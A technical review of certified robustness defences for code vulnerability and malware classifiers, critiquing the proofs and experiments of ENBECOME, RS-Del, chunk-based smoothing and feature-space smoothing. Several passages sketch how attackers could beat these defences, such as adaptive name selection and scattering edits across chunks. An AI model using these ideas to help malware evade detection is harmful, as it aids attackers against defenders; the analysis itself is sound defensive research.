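Unlike the usual definition of success rate, the paper's formula counts every misclassified edited program, even if the model also misclassified the original. But a model that gets 38% of unedited functions wrong would be unlikely to get only 9.74% of edited ones wrong if both figures covered the same functions. The edited programs must therefore come from a selected group, probably functions that the undefended model had classified correctly.

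A certified answer can also be wrong. With ENBECOME, the larger model StarCoder was only 49% accurate on the defect task, yet its average radius was 1.74.

ENBECOME took 0.724 seconds to classify a function, compared with 0.015 for SPACE and 0.010 for RoPGen. The paper weighs this against the long training times of the other two defences, but ENBECOME also spent 1,328 seconds making copies of the 1,000 test functions, and it has to repeat this step for every new function. When copying and training are both counted, SPACE takes less total time than ENBECOME after about 1,100 functions, and RoPGen does after about 69,000. A company that scans a large codebase could pass both points quickly.

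### Where ENBECOME's proof falls short

The proof assumes that an altered name disappears completely. If the attacker changed `buf` to `packet`, copies of the two versions that hide this name must be identical. ENBECOME instead replaces random characters within names. One replacement might turn `buf` into `bQf` and `packet` into `pacQet`, which still differ, so the model could give different answers. Replacing more characters would remove more of the original name, but the theorem requires identical copies, so it doesn't cover the procedure that Han and colleagues tested.

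Replacing each altered name with a neutral placeholder would fix this, but it might reduce accuracy somewhat, as hiding names did for code2vec. Han and colleagues' results don't show by how much.

Multiplying β by the upper bound is a second error. Levine and Feizi subtract the whole of Δ, because the copies that show a changed pixel may be the same ones that voted for the winning label. Han and colleagues multiply two probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose each copy of a function keeps one of seven names and properly hides the others, and the model answers "vulnerable" for five of the seven. With enough copies to measure this share accurately, the formula for two renamings gives 0.71 − 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.51, so ENBECOME would certify the answer. But an attacker who renames two of those five could cut the votes for "vulnerable" to three out of seven and flip the answer. Subtracting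 all of β gives 0.43, which is correctly too low to certify the answer. The multiplier makes no difference when the vote is unanimous, as in the table above.

The reported radii may also be slightly too high. The algorithm appears to return the first number of renamings that fails the test, but the paper's guarantee covers only smaller numbers. For a unanimous vote with one of seven names kept, it would return 4 instead of 3. If the published averages use these returned values, the guaranteed average could be up to one renaming lower than 1.63.

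Even a corrected proof would cover only renaming. Inserting one statement or swapping two declarations puts a program outside the guarantee. ENBECOME did reduce the success of CODA, which also changes loops and conditions, but CODA relies on misleading names too, which ENBECOME's random changes probably disrupted.

The measured success rates don't depend on the proof, so they could still be good evidence, but the paper reports no attack adapted to the defence. Han and colleagues attribute ENBECOME's success to adversarial names being easy to destroy. In a separate test, even a mild setting that altered about 30% of the characters in each selected name cut ALERT's success rate from 47.0% to 10.2%. An attacker who knew about the vote could run all 100 copies for every candidate name and keep the names that lower the winning share. This would take 100 times as many model runs, but it would select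 names that still mislead the model after random changes.

### Deleting bytes at random

A robustness guarantee for malware detectors that read raw bytes must cover insertions. Hiding bytes in place isn't enough, because an insertion shifts every byte after it. RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, makes copies of the file, deleting each byte with a fixed probability *p* and closing the gaps. The detector classifies each shortened copy and chooses the final label by vote.

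Deletion can protect against insertion because it often undoes it. If an attacker inserts *r* bytes, a random copy loses all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. If the attacker removes bytes instead, many copies of the original would have lost the same bytes by chance. Replacing a byte combines the two cases. If the winning label has a vote share of μ, Huang and colleagues prove that its share after any *r* insertions, deletions or replacements is at least

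μ − 1 + pʳ.

If the two labels have equal thresholds, the answer is safe as long as this stays above 0.5. Unlike ENBECOME, RS-Del makes exactly the random changes that its proof assumes.

The formula also shows how much the detector has to give up. If *p* is 0.995, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 138 bytes, so a larger radius requires more deletion. Huang and colleagues tested this with MalConv on a public set of Windows programs:

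| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unedited files | Median certified radius | Median share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |

MalConv was still 96.5% accurate when RS-Del deleted 99.5% of the bytes. Deletion did more harm on a second dataset, collected from the scanning service VirusTotal, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% when RS-Del deleted 99% of the bytes.

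A radius of 137 bytes covers some useful cases. Huang and colleagues ran a large set of hand-written detection rules on malware and found that 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with an edit of that size. But attacks on neural detectors are usually larger. Four of the six attacks in the study made more changes than RS-Del could certify. The smallest displacement limit that Lucas and colleagues used, 1%, allows 2,500 bytes in a 250,000-byte file.

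RS-Del still helped against attacks beyond its certified radius. Four of the six attacks succeeded less often against it than against the undefended MalConv, and the success rate of the displacement attack fell by 20 percentage points. The proof doesn't cover this protection, but these results are better evidence than ENBECOME's because Huang and colleagues adapted the gradient-based attacks to the random deletion.

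The defender can also change the voting thresholds to favour one label. Attackers have a strong reason to make malware look benign and little reason to do the opposite, so it makes sense to favour "malicious". Doing this raised the median radius for that label to as much as 582 bytes without lowering overall accuracy.

Using one deletion rate for every file is probably wasteful, because long inputs can lose a larger share of their content before accuracy suffers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to rates that depend on length, and reports that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit can multiply the number of possible texts by millions, so tolerating only a few more edits can produce an increase of this size. The experiments used ordinary language, so the gain for code is unknown.

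### One vote for each part of the file

Many attacks on malware detectors add one large block of bytes instead of scattering small changes. Gibert, Le and colleagues designed a defence against these attacks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024). It cuts the file into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. Because it classifies every chunk instead of a random sample, the robustness certificate is certain.

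Suppose a 102,400-byte file has 200 chunks, and the detector labels 180 malicious and 20 benign, a lead of 160 votes for malicious. Overwriting a chunk can turn a malicious vote into a benign one, which reduces the lead by two. An attacker could therefore overwrite 80 chunks without changing the result, since ties count as malicious. A block of up to 40,448 bytes touches at most 80 chunks, wherever it starts. An inserted block only adds new votes, so each new chunk reduces the lead by at most one, and the certificate covers insertions of up to 81,408 bytes.

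The insertion proof requires the original chunks to stay the same, so the defence pads the header and each section of the file to a whole number of chunks. A block added between sections then doesn't shift the contents of the next one. Bytes inserted in the middle of a code section would still shift the rest of that section, and the proof doesn't cover such insertions.

The table shows the share of files that MalConv classified correctly with a certificate of the stated size. With the defence, MalConv classified 96.1% of unedited files correctly, compared with 97.0% without it.

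| Block size relative to the file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | Not reported | 43.1% |
| 100% | Not reported | 0% |

These certificates are hundreds of times larger than RS-Del's, but only because the changed bytes are next to each other. In the 200-chunk example, changing one byte in each of 81 chunks could in the worst case flip 81 votes and reverse the answer. Replacing individual instructions throughout a program scatters the changes in this way.

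An attacker can also exceed the limit for inserted blocks, because unused bytes are easy to add. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that detection falls sharply once the added content is as large as the original file. A majority vote works only if most of a malicious file looks malicious, so a small harmful addition to a large legitimate program could be outvoted from the start.

Against an attack that combined several kinds of insertion, the defended MalConv detected 85.2% of 500 malicious files, and the certificates guaranteed detection of 81.6%. The undefended version detected 33.0%. RS-Del detected 66.0%, but this comparison is unfair because Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of the bytes, a rate at which RS-Del's formula gives a certified radius of zero.

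### A radius that doesn't count edits

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to measurements of a file instead of its bytes. Their detector uses 2,381 features, such as statistics about the text and sections in a program. For each of 50 copies, it sets a random 20% of the feature groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise, random amounts that follow a bell curve, to 10% of the remaining features. It calculates the radius as

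R = σ × Φ⁻¹(lower bound on the vote share),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.3 and a lower bound of 0.78, the radius is 0.23.

*Position* (2025) gives the standard form of this result, which assumes noise on the whole input, but here most features receive none. Suppose the model labels a file malicious whenever one feature is below 5, and a file's value for that feature is 4.999. About 96% of the copies would vote "malicious", and for 48 votes out of 50 the formula would give a radius of roughly 0.23. But raising the feature by 0.002 would flip the votes of the 72% of copies that show its exact value. The formula therefore doesn't prove what Giri and colleagues say it does.

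Even a valid radius of this kind would be hard to use. It measures a distance between lists of features, and the paper's plotted radii stay below about 0.30. Any change to a feature that counts sections or imported functions is at least 1, so one small edit to the program could exceed the radius unless the features are rescaled.

The experiments provide little evidence of protection against real edits either. Giri and colleagues edited malware with a tool that rewrites a program's instructions, but the undefended detector still found 99.80% of it, compared with 99.77% of all malware in the unedited test set. Its detection rate fell to 94.77% only after they also altered the features directly, with the same kinds of change they had used to train the defended model.

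### Certificates that cover a security fix

A larger certified radius isn't always better. RS-Del's proof counts insertions, deletions and replacements regardless of what they do, so its radius includes edits that change the correct label. The patch `if (n > 16) return -1;` adds about ten tokens to `sum_header`. If a vulnerability detector deleted tokens at random and certified its answer "vulnerable" against any ten insertions, the certificate would guarantee a false alarm on the patched function. Huang and colleagues point out the same problem in ordinary text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

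In malware detection, a certified "malicious" answer may also cover versions from which someone has removed the harmful code, but flagging those causes only false alarms. A certified "benign" answer is riskier, because if an attacker can make a harmless program malicious by changing fewer bytes than the certified radius, the detector is guaranteed to miss it. This is another reason to set the voting thresholds in favour of "malicious", even though harmless files then get smaller certificates.
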